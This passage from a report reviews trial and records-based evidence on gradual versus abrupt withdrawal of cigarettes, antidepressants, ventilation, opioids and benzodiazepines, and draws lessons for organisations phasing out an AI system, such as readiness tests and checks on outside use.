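The trials also differed in what they tested as gradual quitting. Some tapers lasted about a week and others 18 months, and the support ranged from a booklet to 16 hours of contact with staff. In five of the trials that compared gradual with abrupt quitting, the gradual group got more intensive support. When the reviewers left out comparisons with unequal support, the ratio fell to 0.95, and its interval still included 1.

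Medication is another possible reason. In most of the trials that gave people medication while they cut down, the abrupt group received it only after quit day, if at all, which would have favoured the taper if early medication helps people quit. The English trial gave patches to both groups before quit day. Medication cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the 13 trials without it during the taper also found no difference, with a ratio of 1.01.

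The results differ for varenicline, a drug that partly activates the same receptors in the brain as nicotine. People who cut down while taking it were 48 per cent more likely to quit than people who stopped at once, but this figure comes from a single trial of 314 people, and Lindson and colleagues advise caution about it. In trials where everyone tapered, varenicline and fast-acting nicotine products such as gum both raised quit rates considerably, but most of the evidence does not show that such help makes tapering better than stopping at once with the same help.

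The pooled trials support one of the English findings. In the 11 trials that counted quit attempts, people told to cut down first were 8 per cent less likely to make one. Some people change their minds in the extra time a taper gives them.

### Does a fixed end date help?

Lindson-Hawley and colleagues suspected that gradual quitting needs structure, such as a quit date or targets for cutting down, which people quitting on their own may not set. Both groups in their trial had a quit date, so the trial could not test this.

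The Cochrane reviewers could test only indirectly whether setting a quit date affects how well tapering works compared with stopping at once. Fourteen of the 22 trials set a date and six did not, and the reviewers saw no sign that it made a difference. But the trials also differed in many other ways, which could easily have hidden a moderate benefit.

The evidence on how far away the quit date should be is slightly more direct. In one of the review's trials, with 385 people, some were asked to cut down and quit within four weeks and others over six to nine months. People on the longer schedule were 42 per cent less likely to halve their smoking. They also seemed much less likely to quit, with a ratio of 0.22, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 1.01 and the trial had a high risk of bias. A second, smaller trial compared four weeks with 16, and nobody quit on either schedule.

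The smoking trials don't prove that a fixed and fairly near end date works, but setting one is still a sensible precaution for an organisation, because without it nobody can say that the withdrawal is late.

### When the alternative is not stopping at all

The best argument for tapering concerns people who would refuse to stop at once. *Effect of Varenicline on Smoking Cessation Through Smoking Reduction* (Ebbert, Hughes and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of 1,510 smokers in ten countries who were unwilling or unable to quit within a month but would cut down and try to quit within three. The researchers asked all participants to halve their smoking by week 4, cut it by three-quarters by week 8 and quit by week 12. Half took varenicline for 24 weeks and half a placebo.

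From week 15 to week 24, 32.1 per cent of the varenicline group stayed off cigarettes, against 6.9 per cent of the placebo group. From week 21 to the end of the year, the figures were 27.0 and 9.9 per cent. These are impressive results for people who had not been ready to quit. But nobody in the trial was told to stop at once, so it shows the drug's value during a taper but not whether the taper was the right speed. Participants also had up to 28 short counselling sessions, more than most smokers could expect. Pfizer, which sells varenicline, paid for the trial and employed six of its ten authors.

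Most people fell behind the schedule. Even with varenicline, only 47 per cent had halved their smoking by week 4, and only 26 per cent had cut it by three-quarters by week 8. More than 26 per cent were abstinent from week 15, so some must have quit after missing the three-quarters target. Among successful quitters, the median time to stopping was 50 days on varenicline, well before the deadline, and 85 days on placebo, almost exactly at the deadline. This suggests that the deadline mattered more to people without the drug.

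Ebbert and colleagues note that only about 8 per cent of American smokers say they are ready to quit in the next month. An offer that appeals to the others could produce more quitters even if each person is less likely to succeed. Based on the six-month results of the English trial, a gradual programme would need to attract about 42 per cent more smokers than an abrupt one to produce the same number of quitters (22.0 divided by 15.5 is 1.42), assuming the extra recruits did as well as the rest. They might do worse, as people who preferred tapering did.

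*Effect of Smoking Reduction Therapy on Smoking Cessation for Smokers*, a meta-analysis of 14 trials in people who did not intend to quit, also found that support for cutting down raised quit rates when combined with varenicline or nicotine replacement.

This argument can apply to an organisation that is free to keep its AI system. If the staff would block an immediate stop, a taper they accept may be the only way to begin. The argument is weak when a regulator or court has ordered the withdrawal, because the organisation must then stop whether its staff are ready or not.

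### When the supplier changes the product

In the trials so far, smokers had to cut down themselves. In *Effect of Immediate vs Gradual Reduction in Nicotine Content of Cigarettes*, Hatsukami, Luo and colleagues (2018) reduced the nicotine in the cigarettes instead. Of the smoking trials described here, theirs comes closest to a provider or regulator taking a product away from its users. The US Food and Drug Administration was considering a rule that would remove most of the nicotine from all cigarettes, and had to decide whether to do so in one step.

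The trial enrolled 1,250 daily smokers who did not plan to quit in the next 30 days. For 20 weeks the researchers gave them free cigarettes in packs that did not show the nicotine content. One group of 503 switched immediately from ordinary cigarettes to ones with 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, about a fortieth of the usual amount. A second group of 498 started at the usual 15.5 milligrams and dropped every four weeks, to 11.7, 5.2, 2.4 and finally 0.4. The control group of 249 stayed at 15.5.

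| | Immediate cut | Gradual cut | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide in breath, 20-week average (parts per million) | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| Cigarettes smoked per day | 15.3 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Cigarettes per day from outside the study | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Left before the end of week 20 | 32% | 19% | 14% |

The immediate group took in less of the harmful substances in smoke. Its level of a chemical the body makes from acrolein, a toxic gas, was 17 per cent lower than the gradual group's and 19 per cent lower than the control group's. Its level of a marker for polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of toxic compounds, was 12 and 14 per cent lower respectively.

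The gradual group did no better on any of these three measures than the control group, whose cigarettes never changed. It took in about 31 per cent less nicotine than the control group but smoked nearly as many cigarettes. Earlier studies had suggested that people compensate by smoking more when nicotine falls to an intermediate level. An organisation could likewise measure the wrong thing if it counted how often staff open an AI system, when the regulator is worried about how many decisions still rely on its output.

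The timetable explains part of this result. The gradual group smoked ordinary cigarettes for the first four weeks and reached the lowest level only for the last four. The trial therefore measured the disadvantage of the delay over 20 weeks, and the difference between the groups might have narrowed later.

The immediate cut was harder on people. In the first week, withdrawal symptoms averaged 9.3 on a 32-point scale in the immediate group and 6.7 in the gradual group, though the difference was no longer significant after that. Within the first four weeks, 16 per cent of the immediate group left the trial, compared with 6 per cent of each of the others. The researchers had to estimate the missing measurements, so if many of those who left went back to their old brand, the results make the immediate cut look better than it was.

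People who stayed in the study also smoked cigarettes from elsewhere. These made up about a quarter of the cigarettes that the immediate group reported smoking and about a ninth of those that the gradual group reported. In urine tests in week 20, 54 per cent of those still in the immediate group had nicotine levels low enough to show that they were mainly smoking the study cigarettes, compared with 69 per cent of those still in the gradual group. Counting everyone who had left as a failure lowers these figures to 39 and 57 per cent.

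A real ban might lead to more cheating than the trial did, or less. Ordinary cigarettes were on sale in nearby shops during the trial, which made cheating easier than it would be under a national ban. But the researchers also gave away the study cigarettes and offered bonuses for sticking to them. Hatsukami and colleagues argue that legal alternatives such as nicotine gum or electronic cigarettes would reduce demand for illegal cigarettes. NIDA, the American drug-abuse institute that helped pay for the trial, took the results to favour an immediate cut.

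The immediate group took in less smoke than the others, even with the extra outside cigarettes. But staff may similarly turn to private accounts if an organisation switches off an AI system overnight, so its use may not end there. Abrupt withdrawal needs checks on outside use from the first day, and probably an approved alternative.

### From smokers to organisations

In the English trial, more of the gradual group missed the last appointment before quit day, while in the American trial more of the immediate group dropped out. This may be because the English gradual group had to hold back every day for two weeks, whereas the American gradual group only had to smoke the cigarettes in the packet. If the same is true of organisations, staff will keep to a taper better when an administrator lowers the limit on what the AI system can process than when managers ask them to use it a little less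 each week.

Among people ready to quit, stopping gradually led to about as much lasting abstinence as stopping at once, or somewhat less, and in the American trial it prolonged exposure. These results are evidence against the assumption that gradual stopping naturally lasts longer.

Trials of quitting smoking cannot show what happens to other people who rely on the thing being withdrawn. In the previous section's model, *k*, the harm from a week with no work done, is close to zero for cigarettes because nobody else depends on a smoker's cigarettes. If *k* is zero, a taper can be worth its extra exposure only if it makes people more likely to stop for good. A hospital that withdraws an AI system may have to accept more exposure, and even a higher risk of relapse, to keep reading urgent scans. To settle the question for a radiology department, a trial would have to count missed tumours as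 well as radiologists who went back to the AI.

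## Randomised trials of stopping antidepressants and mechanical ventilation

Antidepressants and ventilators resemble an AI system in a critical function more than cigarettes do, because the patient may need them. An antidepressant can keep depression from returning, and a ventilator breathes for someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. When doctors withdraw either one, the patient may be unable to manage without it.

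Doctors usually taper an antidepressant and watch for trouble. With a ventilator, they can also withdraw support for an hour or two while staying at the bedside, then either restore it or remove it for good. A test like this, which the smoking trials did not include, is probably the most useful idea here for an organisation giving up AI.

### What happened when patients stopped

*Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis, Marston and colleagues, 2021) reported the ANTLER trial, which enrolled 478 patients from 150 general practices. All had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, most for three years or more, and felt well enough to consider stopping. The researchers randomly assigned 238 to continue and 240 to stop. Everyone received identical-looking capsules so that neither patients nor doctors would know who was still taking the drug.

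Most of the stopping group took half their usual dose for a month, then half a dose every other day for a month, and then a placebo. People on fluoxetine, which stays in the body for a long time, tapered for only one month.

Within a year, 135 people in the stopping group (56 per cent) had relapsed into depression, against 92 in the continuing group (39 per cent). The hazard ratio was 2.06 (confidence interval 1.56 to 2.70), so at any point in the year, people who had not yet relapsed were about twice as likely to do so if they were in the stopping group. At the continuing group's rate, about 93 of the stopping group would have relapsed anyway, so stopping accounted for about 42 relapses, or about one for every six people who stopped.

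So the drug made an important difference to a minority of these patients. Of those who stopped, 44 per cent did not relapse during the year, while many of those who continued relapsed despite taking it. By the end of the trial, 39 per cent of the stopping group had gone back to an antidepressant prescribed by their own doctor.

ANTLER had no group that stopped abruptly, so it measured the risk of stopping, not the effect of speed. Its patients were also unusual. Only about 6 per cent of the more than 23,000 people who were sent letters responded. The trial excluded anyone taking paroxetine or venlafaxine, partly because stopping those drugs causes withdrawal symptoms, so it may understate how hard stopping can be.

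### When withdrawal looks like relapse

Some of the 42 extra relapses may not have been a return of depression. Lewis and colleagues counted a relapse when a patient reported two weeks of low mood or loss of interest, together with at least one other symptom such as tiredness, poor concentration or bad sleep. Stopping an antidepressant can itself temporarily cause similar symptoms.

The timing fits either explanation. At twelve weeks, a few weeks after most of the stopping group had taken their last active dose, that group scored 2.2 points worse than the other on a 27-point depression scale. It also reported an average of 3.1 new or worse withdrawal symptoms, against 1.3. By the end of the year, the gap in depression scores had shrunk to 0.4 points. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people recovered because they had restarted treatment, but temporary withdrawal symptoms would also have faded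 by then. Horowitz, Wallis and Moncrieff argue in *Continuing antidepressants or not* (2026) that trials of this kind are flawed evidence for taking antidepressants long term.

Doctors who mistake withdrawal for relapse may keep a patient for years on a drug the patient no longer needs, as Horowitz and Taylor (2019) warn in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms*. Doctors may also make the opposite mistake and tell a seriously depressed person to wait for the symptoms to pass.

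Researchers disagree about how common withdrawal symptoms are. *Safe discontinuation of antidepressants in individuals with clinically remitted depressive disorders* (Ostuzzi, Gastaldon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Henssler and colleagues, which found that about 31 per cent of people who stop antidepressants have symptoms and nearly 3 per cent have severe ones. About half of those symptoms might come from expecting to feel ill, which Henssler's team estimated by subtracting the rate of symptoms among people who stopped taking a placebo. An older review had suggested that about half of people get symptoms and that half of those cases are severe.

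Moncrieff and colleagues, in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, object to the subtraction because the placebo figures came from a different set of studies, and because a mild headache after a placebo is not equivalent to dizziness that makes someone fall over. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) reply in *Double counting, double standards* that their critics excluded the data from 97 per cent of the patients and ignored the placebo results. Some subtraction seems right, since people get headaches whether or not they have just stopped a drug. But it corrects only the number of people with symptoms, not the severity of those symptoms, which matters at least as much to the people who have them.

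A 2025 meta-analysis by Kalfas and colleagues, with 17,828 participants, found that stopping mainly causes dizziness, nausea and other bodily complaints in the early weeks, without a significant increase in depressive symptoms, according to a summary by Ostuzzi and colleagues. This suggests that depression after stopping should be taken seriously as a possible relapse. Swissinfo's *Stopping antidepressants can trigger withdrawal symptoms* (2026) reports on a newer study that seems to conflict with this, finding that people who feel unwell after stopping are usually in withdrawal, not relapsing. The two findings may be compatible, because Kalfas and colleagues averaged over everyone who stopped, while the newer study concerns the people who felt unwell.

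Gesund.at's *Antidepressiva* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, adds that the symptoms often fade once the dose is stable. Symptoms suggest withdrawal if they start soon after a dose cut, or if they are new and not normally caused by depression, such as electric "zaps" in the head. If the cause is still unclear, the doctor can hold the dose steady and see whether the symptoms fade.

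An organisation could do the same. If a backlog appears when a radiology department cuts its AI system's share of the scans, the manager can hold the share steady for a few weeks and see whether the backlog shrinks. The manager also needs to know how often reports were late while the AI was running normally, because otherwise people may blame the withdrawal for delays that would have happened anyway.

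### Comparing the ways of stopping

Few trials have directly compared one speed of stopping with another. A network meta-analysis can compare them indirectly through an option that several trials included. If one trial compares abrupt stopping with continuing, and another compares a slow taper with continuing, dividing the first risk ratio by the second gives a risk ratio for abrupt stopping versus a slow taper. This result is reliable only if the two trials had similar patients.

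Zaccoletti and colleagues published such an analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in December 2025. It covered 76 trials with 17,379 participants who had partly or fully recovered from depression or anxiety, according to *Stopping antidepressants safely*, a summary on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf. The analysis counted a taper of up to four weeks as fast and anything longer as slow. The outcome was relapse, so a ratio below 1 means a lower risk of relapse than with stopping abruptly.

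| Compared with stopping abruptly | Risk ratio for relapse | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing, with psychological support | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| Continuing | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Slow taper, with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Fast taper, with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.27 to 1.01 |
| Continuing at a reduced dose | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Abrupt stop, with psychological support | 0.73 | 0.30 to 1.78 |
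| Slow taper alone | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.18 |

A slow taper with psychological support did about as well as staying on the drug, but a slow taper alone had no established advantage over stopping at once. The interval for that second comparison is wide, from 44 per cent fewer relapses to 18 per cent more, so a useful benefit remains possible. In a separate analysis of tapers longer than 12 weeks, the researchers again found a benefit only with psychological support.

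ANTLER offers a rough check on these figures. The table implies that people who taper slowly without support relapse about 1.6 times as often as people who continue (0.81 divided by 0.51). In ANTLER, where most people tapered for two months, the ratio was 1.45.

The evidence favouring slow tapers with support is weaker than it looks. Only 5 per cent of all participants received psychological support (cognitive behavioural therapy or similar). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar said that between a quarter and more than half of these tapering groups were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. If so, part of the protection may have come from the drug. Another psychiatrist, Hamish McAllister-Williams, said that the comparison in the largest of these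 studies was with an antidepressant that was not working very well.

The effect of the taper is also hard to separate from that of the therapy. Dividing the ratio for a supported slow taper by the ratio for a supported abrupt stop gives 0.71, which favours the taper, but the estimate for the abrupt stop is so imprecise that this could easily be chance. The trials do suggest that a longer timetable by itself protects people less than its popularity implies.

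Therapy gives a patient another way of staying well. For a fraud team losing its AI system, the closest equivalent is probably training and time to practise. A manager who offers a longer timetable without either is copying only the slow withdrawal, which is the less effective part of the treatment.

Advising people to stop achieves even less. In *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*, a primary care trial, 6 per cent of patients whose doctors received advice to stop the drug came off it, compared with 8 per cent of the comparison group. A memo asking departments to gradually stop using an AI system may be just as ineffective.

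### Why the last cut can be the largest

Horowitz and Taylor argue that the usual tapers fail because they are the wrong shape. Many antidepressants work by blocking the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. As with benzodiazepines, each milligram matters more at low doses, here because ordinary doses already block most of the transporters. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, a review of 17 brain-imaging studies with 294 participants, found that the share of transporters blocked levels off at about 80 per cent, at roughly the usual minimum dose.

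The reviewers fitted the data with a standard equation in which the share of transporters blocked equals *M* × dose / (dose + *K*). *M* is the highest share the drug can block, and *K* is the dose that blocks half of that. For example, if *M* were 92 per cent and *K* were 3 milligrams, the drug would block 80 per cent of transporters at 20 milligrams, the minimum daily dose of citalopram.

Suppose a patient on 20 milligrams comes off in four equal cuts of 5 milligrams. The first cut lowers the share of blocked transporters from 80 per cent to 77, the second to 71 and the third to 58. The last cut lowers it from 58 per cent to zero, about 17 times the change from the first.

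A hyperbolic taper makes the cuts smaller as the dose falls, so that each cut removes a similar amount of the drug's effect. In *A New Proposal for SSRI Withdrawal*, Sazima (2019) published dose tables for doctors based on Horowitz and Taylor's work. The citalopram doses below come from his tables, and the percentages come from the illustrative equation.

| Daily dose of citalopram | Transporters blocked |
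|---|---|
| 20 mg | 80% |
| 10 mg | 71% |
| 5 mg | 58% |
| 3.4 mg | 49% |
| 2.3 mg | 40% |
| 1.5 mg | 31% |
| 0.8 mg | 19% |
| 0.4 mg | 11% |
| 0 | 0% |

Each step removes about 9 to 13 percentage points. More than half of the steps come after the patient has reached 5 milligrams, when a taper with equal cuts would have one cut left.

By this reasoning, ANTLER's taper ended with something close to an abrupt stop. Before switching to placebo, someone who had been on 20 milligrams of citalopram was taking 10 milligrams every other day, an average of 5 a day. If the average dose determines the effect, the switch removed nearly three-quarters of the original effect at once.

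The curve itself has good support, though the imaging studies were small. It is less certain that following it makes stopping easier, because nobody had published a randomised comparison of equal and hyperbolic cuts when Ostuzzi and colleagues wrote in 2026. The main evidence comes from patients who tapered this way without a comparison group. In *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants* (van Os and Groot, 2023), for example, 608 Dutch patients, most of whom had failed to stop before, rated their withdrawal every day as they tapered. Such a study cannot show how the same people would have fared with a quicker taper.

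Short tapers have been tested more often, with mixed conclusions. Horowitz and Taylor say that tapers of two to four weeks have minimal benefits over stopping abruptly. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of several classes of drugs, concludes that tapers of one to three weeks make withdrawal symptoms less frequent.

Ostuzzi and colleagues are now running a trial of 150 patients at four Italian university hospitals and expect to complete follow-up by July 2027. One group makes equal dose cuts over 4 to 10 weeks. The other follows a hyperbolic taper, cutting the dose by 20 to 25 per cent every fortnight over 12 to 20 weeks. If the hyperbolic group does better, the reason could be the extra weeks rather than the shape of the taper. Patients also know which schedule they are on, which could affect how they feel. A Dutch trial of 200 people on paroxetine or venlafaxine, listed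 in the register Onderzoek met mensen, avoids this second problem by hiding from patients whether they are on a two-step reduction or a gradual taper.

Patients may not finish such a long taper. In the interview study *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, few of the patients who tried to cut down followed their hyperbolic plan through the lowest doses. Some found it too long or complicated and took tablets on alternate days instead, and one just stopped taking them.

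No study has plotted the equivalent curve for an organisation, but a similar one could arise. If a bank took an AI system off 90 per cent of its payment checks but still let analysts consult it on difficult cases, most of the hard decisions would still depend on it, and removing the final 10 per cent would be the largest step. If the bank instead started with the difficult cases and left the AI sorting routine ones, the first step would be the largest. To find out which pattern applies, the bank would have to check how often the system's answer changes an analyst's decision, and plan the cuts around that.

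### Testing whether a patient can breathe alone

Ventilators save lives but can cause dangerous complications, so patients are at risk if they come off one too early or too late. Esteban, Frutos and colleagues (1995), in *A comparison of four methods of weaning patients from mechanical ventilation*, studied 546 patients in 14 Spanish hospitals. The patients had been on a ventilator for an average of seven and a half days, and their doctors thought they were ready to begin coming off.

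The researchers first tested whether each patient could breathe without the ventilator. Staff disconnected the machine but left the breathing tube in place, and the patient breathed oxygen-enriched air through it for up to two hours. A doctor ended the test and staff restored full support if the patient showed any of several predefined signs of distress, such as more than 35 breaths a minute, blood oxygen below 90 per cent or a heart rate above 140.

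Of the 546 patients, 416 (76 per cent) completed the two hours and needed no taper. Doctors removed the tube from 372 of them straight away, but had to put it back in 58 of those (16 per cent) within 48 hours.

The other 130 showed distress, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four methods. Two methods tapered support. In intermittent mandatory ventilation, the machine delivered a set number of breaths a minute, and staff lowered that number at least twice a day if they could. In pressure support, the machine assisted each breath the patient took, and staff reduced the assistance. The other two methods repeated the unaided test once or several times a day, with full support in between.

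| Method | Patients | Median time to come off | Middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer machine breaths | 29 | 5 days | 3 to 11 days |
| Weaker push with each breath | 37 | 4 days | 2 to 12 days |
| Several tests a day | 33 | 3 days | 2 to 6 days |
| One test a day | 31 | 3 days | 1 to 6 days |

After adjustment for differences between patients, those given one breathing test a day came off the ventilator at 2.83 times the rate of those given progressively fewer machine breaths (confidence interval 1.36 to 5.89), and at 2.05 times the rate of those given gradually reduced pressure support (1.04 to 4.04). These ratios compare how quickly patients were leaving the ventilator at any given moment, so they don't mean that weaning took a third or half as long. The median times differed by only a day or two, but the slowest patients on the tapers took much longer.

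The tapers were slow partly because of how people carried them out. Esteban and colleagues calculated that most patients whose machine breaths were gradually reduced could in theory have reached the finishing level within 24 hours, but the median was five days. A patient who is breathing comfortably with some help may be able to breathe with none. During a taper, nobody finds out until the help reaches a low level, whereas a daily test checks every day.

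These were small groups, and an earlier trial had reached a different result. Brochard and colleagues found that weaning took an average of 5.7 days with pressure support, 8.5 with unaided tests and 9.9 with fewer machine breaths. Esteban and colleagues suspect that strict finishing rules slowed the other methods in that trial, since patients had to manage on four or fewer machine breaths a minute for at least 24 hours before the tube came out. *When to wean from a ventilator* (Frutos-Vivar and Esteban, 2003) cites a review of four such studies that found no method clearly best, though reducing machine breaths may take longer. The evidence therefore supports testing first more strongly than it supports any particular method after a failed test.

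A later trial, *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously* (Ely, Baker and colleagues, 1996), did not rely on individual doctors to decide when to test. Staff checked patients every day, and in one of the two groups anyone who met the criteria automatically had a two-hour test of breathing unaided. According to *Weaning Physicians from Weaning* (1997), a commentary on the trial, if a patient passed, an investigator told the doctor in person that the patient had an 85 per cent chance of staying off the machine for 48 hours. After reviewing this trial and six other studies, Frutos-Vivar and Esteban concluded that the best way to know when to start weaning is a formal protocol run by nurses or respiratory therapists.

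The test can also be short. In a trial of 526 patients, 75.9 per cent of those who had a 30-minute test were still off the ventilator after 48 hours, against 73.0 per cent of those who had a two-hour test. Patients can also have some breathing support during the test. When researchers gave some patients just enough pressure to offset the effort of breathing through a tube, 14 per cent failed the test, compared with 22 per cent of those given none. After 48 hours, 70 per cent of the patients given pressure and 63 per cent of the others were still off the ventilator, a difference that chance could explain.

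Frutos-Vivar and Esteban recommend waiting 24 hours after a failed test, because failure can exhaust the breathing muscles, which may need at least a day to recover.

### A readiness test for an AI system

A hospital could run a similar test on its chest scans. For one day, radiologists would read all of them without seeing the AI's results, while the system kept running in the background. The hospital would decide beforehand what should end the test, such as an urgent scan going unread for an hour. If that happened, staff would get the AI back at once and the hospital would find out what went wrong. If the department passed, the hospital would switch the system off for good instead of continuing to reduce its use.

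This could prevent a common waste of time. The Spanish doctors had thought all 546 patients were ready to start weaning, but three-quarters turned out to be ready to come off the ventilator immediately. Some departments that ask for a six-month taper may also be ready to stop using their AI system immediately. Leaving the decision to a department's manager is risky, because the manager has good reasons to delay the test. A fixed schedule and an outside assessor would serve the same purpose as the nurses' protocol in intensive care.

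One day is probably too short a test, though. A patient breathing unaided faces much the same task every hour, while a bank's fraud team may cope on a quiet Tuesday and fail at the end of the month. Staff can also get through one bad day by working overtime. The test should last long enough to include periods of heavy demand and staff working their normal hours.

In the Spanish trial, testing patients several times a day was not clearly better than testing them once, so the tests may have helped mainly by revealing recovery rather than by building strength. A patient who fails a breathing test on Monday may pass on Thursday because the illness has eased, but staff improve only by doing the work. An organisation needs to build staff's ability as well as measure it, so it should add practice sessions between tests.

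Even a good test passes some people who are not ready, such as the 58 patients who needed their tubes back. Doctors could reinsert the tubes, but restarting an antidepressant is less reliable. *Loss of responsiveness on reinstatement of antidepressants after treatment interruption* describes one study in which 26 per cent of 58 people who restarted duloxetine did not respond to it. An AI system may be even harder to restore if the provider has retired the model or the hospital has let its contract lapse, so the hospital should keep the model available and the contract in force until staff have handled a few busy weeks without the system.

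Restoring the system also has to be lawful and reasonably safe. If it is not, the only useful readiness test is one the hospital ran before it had to stop using the system.

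## Health records of patients taken off opioids and benzodiazepines

Suddenly stopping a benzodiazepine after long use can cause seizures and delirium, which may kill a patient at home before anyone notices, whereas staff can immediately reconnect a patient who struggles without a ventilator. Few researchers would randomly assign people to that risk. Ten American medical societies found only two randomised trials comparing a taper with a sudden stop when they wrote the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The trials had 70 participants in total, and the tapers lasted only seven or eight days. People who tapered had milder withdrawal symptoms and less insomnia for up to four weeks, but the trials found no difference in how many came off the drug or later went back to it.

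Most other evidence comes from insurance records, where confounding is the main problem. Doctors often reduce a dose because a patient is already doing badly, for instance after a fall or when they suspect addiction, and this tends to make tapering look more dangerous than it is. The bias may be larger for sudden stops, if doctors act fastest when they are most alarmed.

### Overdoses after opioid doses fell

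Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients*, studied 113,618 Americans who had been on a stable opioid dose, equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, for a year. The researchers counted a taper when the average dose over 60 days fell by 15 per cent or more. They compared the months after a taper with the months before or without one.

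| Hospital or emergency visits per 100 people per year | Before or without a taper | After a taper | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, drug or alcohol withdrawal, or alcohol intoxication | 5.5 | 9.3 | 1.68 (1.53 to 1.85) |
| Depression, anxiety or a suicide attempt | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.28 (1.96 to 2.65) |

Each extra 10 percentage points in a patient's steepest monthly dose cut was associated with a 9 per cent rise in the overdose measure and an 18 per cent rise in mental health crises. If that pattern held for cuts of every size, a patient whose dose fell by half in a month would have about 1.4 times the overdose rate and 1.9 times the crisis rate of one whose dose fell by a tenth.

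But the patients who tapered were already worse off. They took higher doses, more often took benzodiazepines as well, and had higher rates of past overdose, drug use disorder, depression and anxiety. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but insurance claims do not record what worried doctors when they cut the dose. The same problem affects the findings on tapering speed. Only about a fifth of the tapers led to a complete stop at any point in the follow-up, so the study is mainly about reducing opioids rather than stopping them.

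Poor support may explain some of the harm. Joshua Fenton, the study's senior author, feared that most tapering patients were not getting close follow-up, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021).

### Fairer comparisons

Comparing the same patients before and after tapering can reduce confounding. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) did this with 19,377 people from the same records in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*. In the second year after a taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times its pre-taper level, and the rate of mental health crises was 1.52 times its pre-taper level.

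This comparison removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as a decades-long drinking problem, but not the effect of a new problem that prompted the taper and then got worse. The researchers had also chosen people who had just had a year of steady doses, so some were likely to do worse afterwards even without a taper.

People who had stopped opioids completely by the start of the second year had little or no increase in overdose or withdrawal (ratio 1.09, interval 0.88 to 1.36). Those whose dose had returned to about its old level had the largest increase, with a ratio of 2.16. Perhaps only people who were coping managed to finish the taper, while doctors raised the dose again for those who were not, so the difference may not mean that finishing a taper protects people.

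Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, addressed the main bias more directly by excluding patients with signs of opioid misuse. They also addressed the timing problem that a patient has to survive long enough to have a taper. They made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one each to a stable dose, a taper and an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's real doses no longer fitted its plan, and gave the remaining records extra weight to make up for those dropped.

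| Plan | Overdose, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempt within 11 months | The same, counting patients only while they kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dose | 0.96% | 0.93% |
| Taper | 1.10% | 1.15% |
| Abrupt stop | 1.28% | 1.03% |

Tapering was still associated with more harm than a stable dose, but the risk was only 1.15 times as high (1.04 to 1.27), or about one extra event for every 670 tapers. Larochelle and colleagues think that confounding and other biases explain at least part of the larger harms found in earlier studies. The increase was greater at high doses. Among people taking the equivalent of 200 milligrams of morphine or more, 1.64 per cent of those who tapered had an event, compared with 1.25 per cent of those who stayed on a stable dose.

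The study cannot show whether tapering is safer than stopping abruptly. Stopping abruptly looks worse in one column and better in the other, but with fewer than 7,000 such cases, chance could explain both results. Many of the abrupt stops did not last, and by the ninth month a quarter of the people who had stopped this way were back on at least 56 per cent of their old dose. The records also leave out anyone who died without reaching a doctor, so the worst consequences of stopping abruptly could be missing from the data.

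Tapering had more favourable results in studies of other patients. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose among people without an opioid use disorder. About 70 per cent of its patients took doses too low for inclusion in Agnoli and colleagues' study. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found fewer overdoses among patients who began tapering within three months of reaching long-term, high-dose use. Stopping may be easier before dependence deepens, though doctors may also have started with the patients who seemed most likely to cope.

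The findings also depend on which outcomes are measured. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2022) cites a study in which stopping long-term, high-dose opioids was associated with more suicides but fewer overdoses. Similarly, a bank that stopped using an AI system and counted only wrongly blocked payments could miss a rise in fraud.

*Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, gathered 15 studies with 826,726 participants, and 14 of the studies used administrative data. Pooling them makes the answer more precise but does not remove the confounding, so more records of the same kind will not settle the question.

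### Deaths after stopping benzodiazepines

*Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy* (Maust, Petzold and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method of copying records to study 353,576 people who had taken a stable dose for a year. Among those not taking opioids, 5.5 per cent of the people who stopped died within a year, compared with 3.5 per cent of those who continued. Among people who also took opioids, the figures were 6.3 and 3.9 per cent. Maust and colleagues had expected stopping to save lives. If stopping caused the difference, it led to roughly one additional death within a year for every 45 people who stopped.

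Brunner and colleagues doubt that it did. They point out that doctors may have stopped the drug because a patient's liver was failing or the patient had begun to fall or become confused, and that the study did not account for how fast people stopped. Maust, who helped write the guideline containing this criticism, accepts in his own paper that some confounding probably remains.

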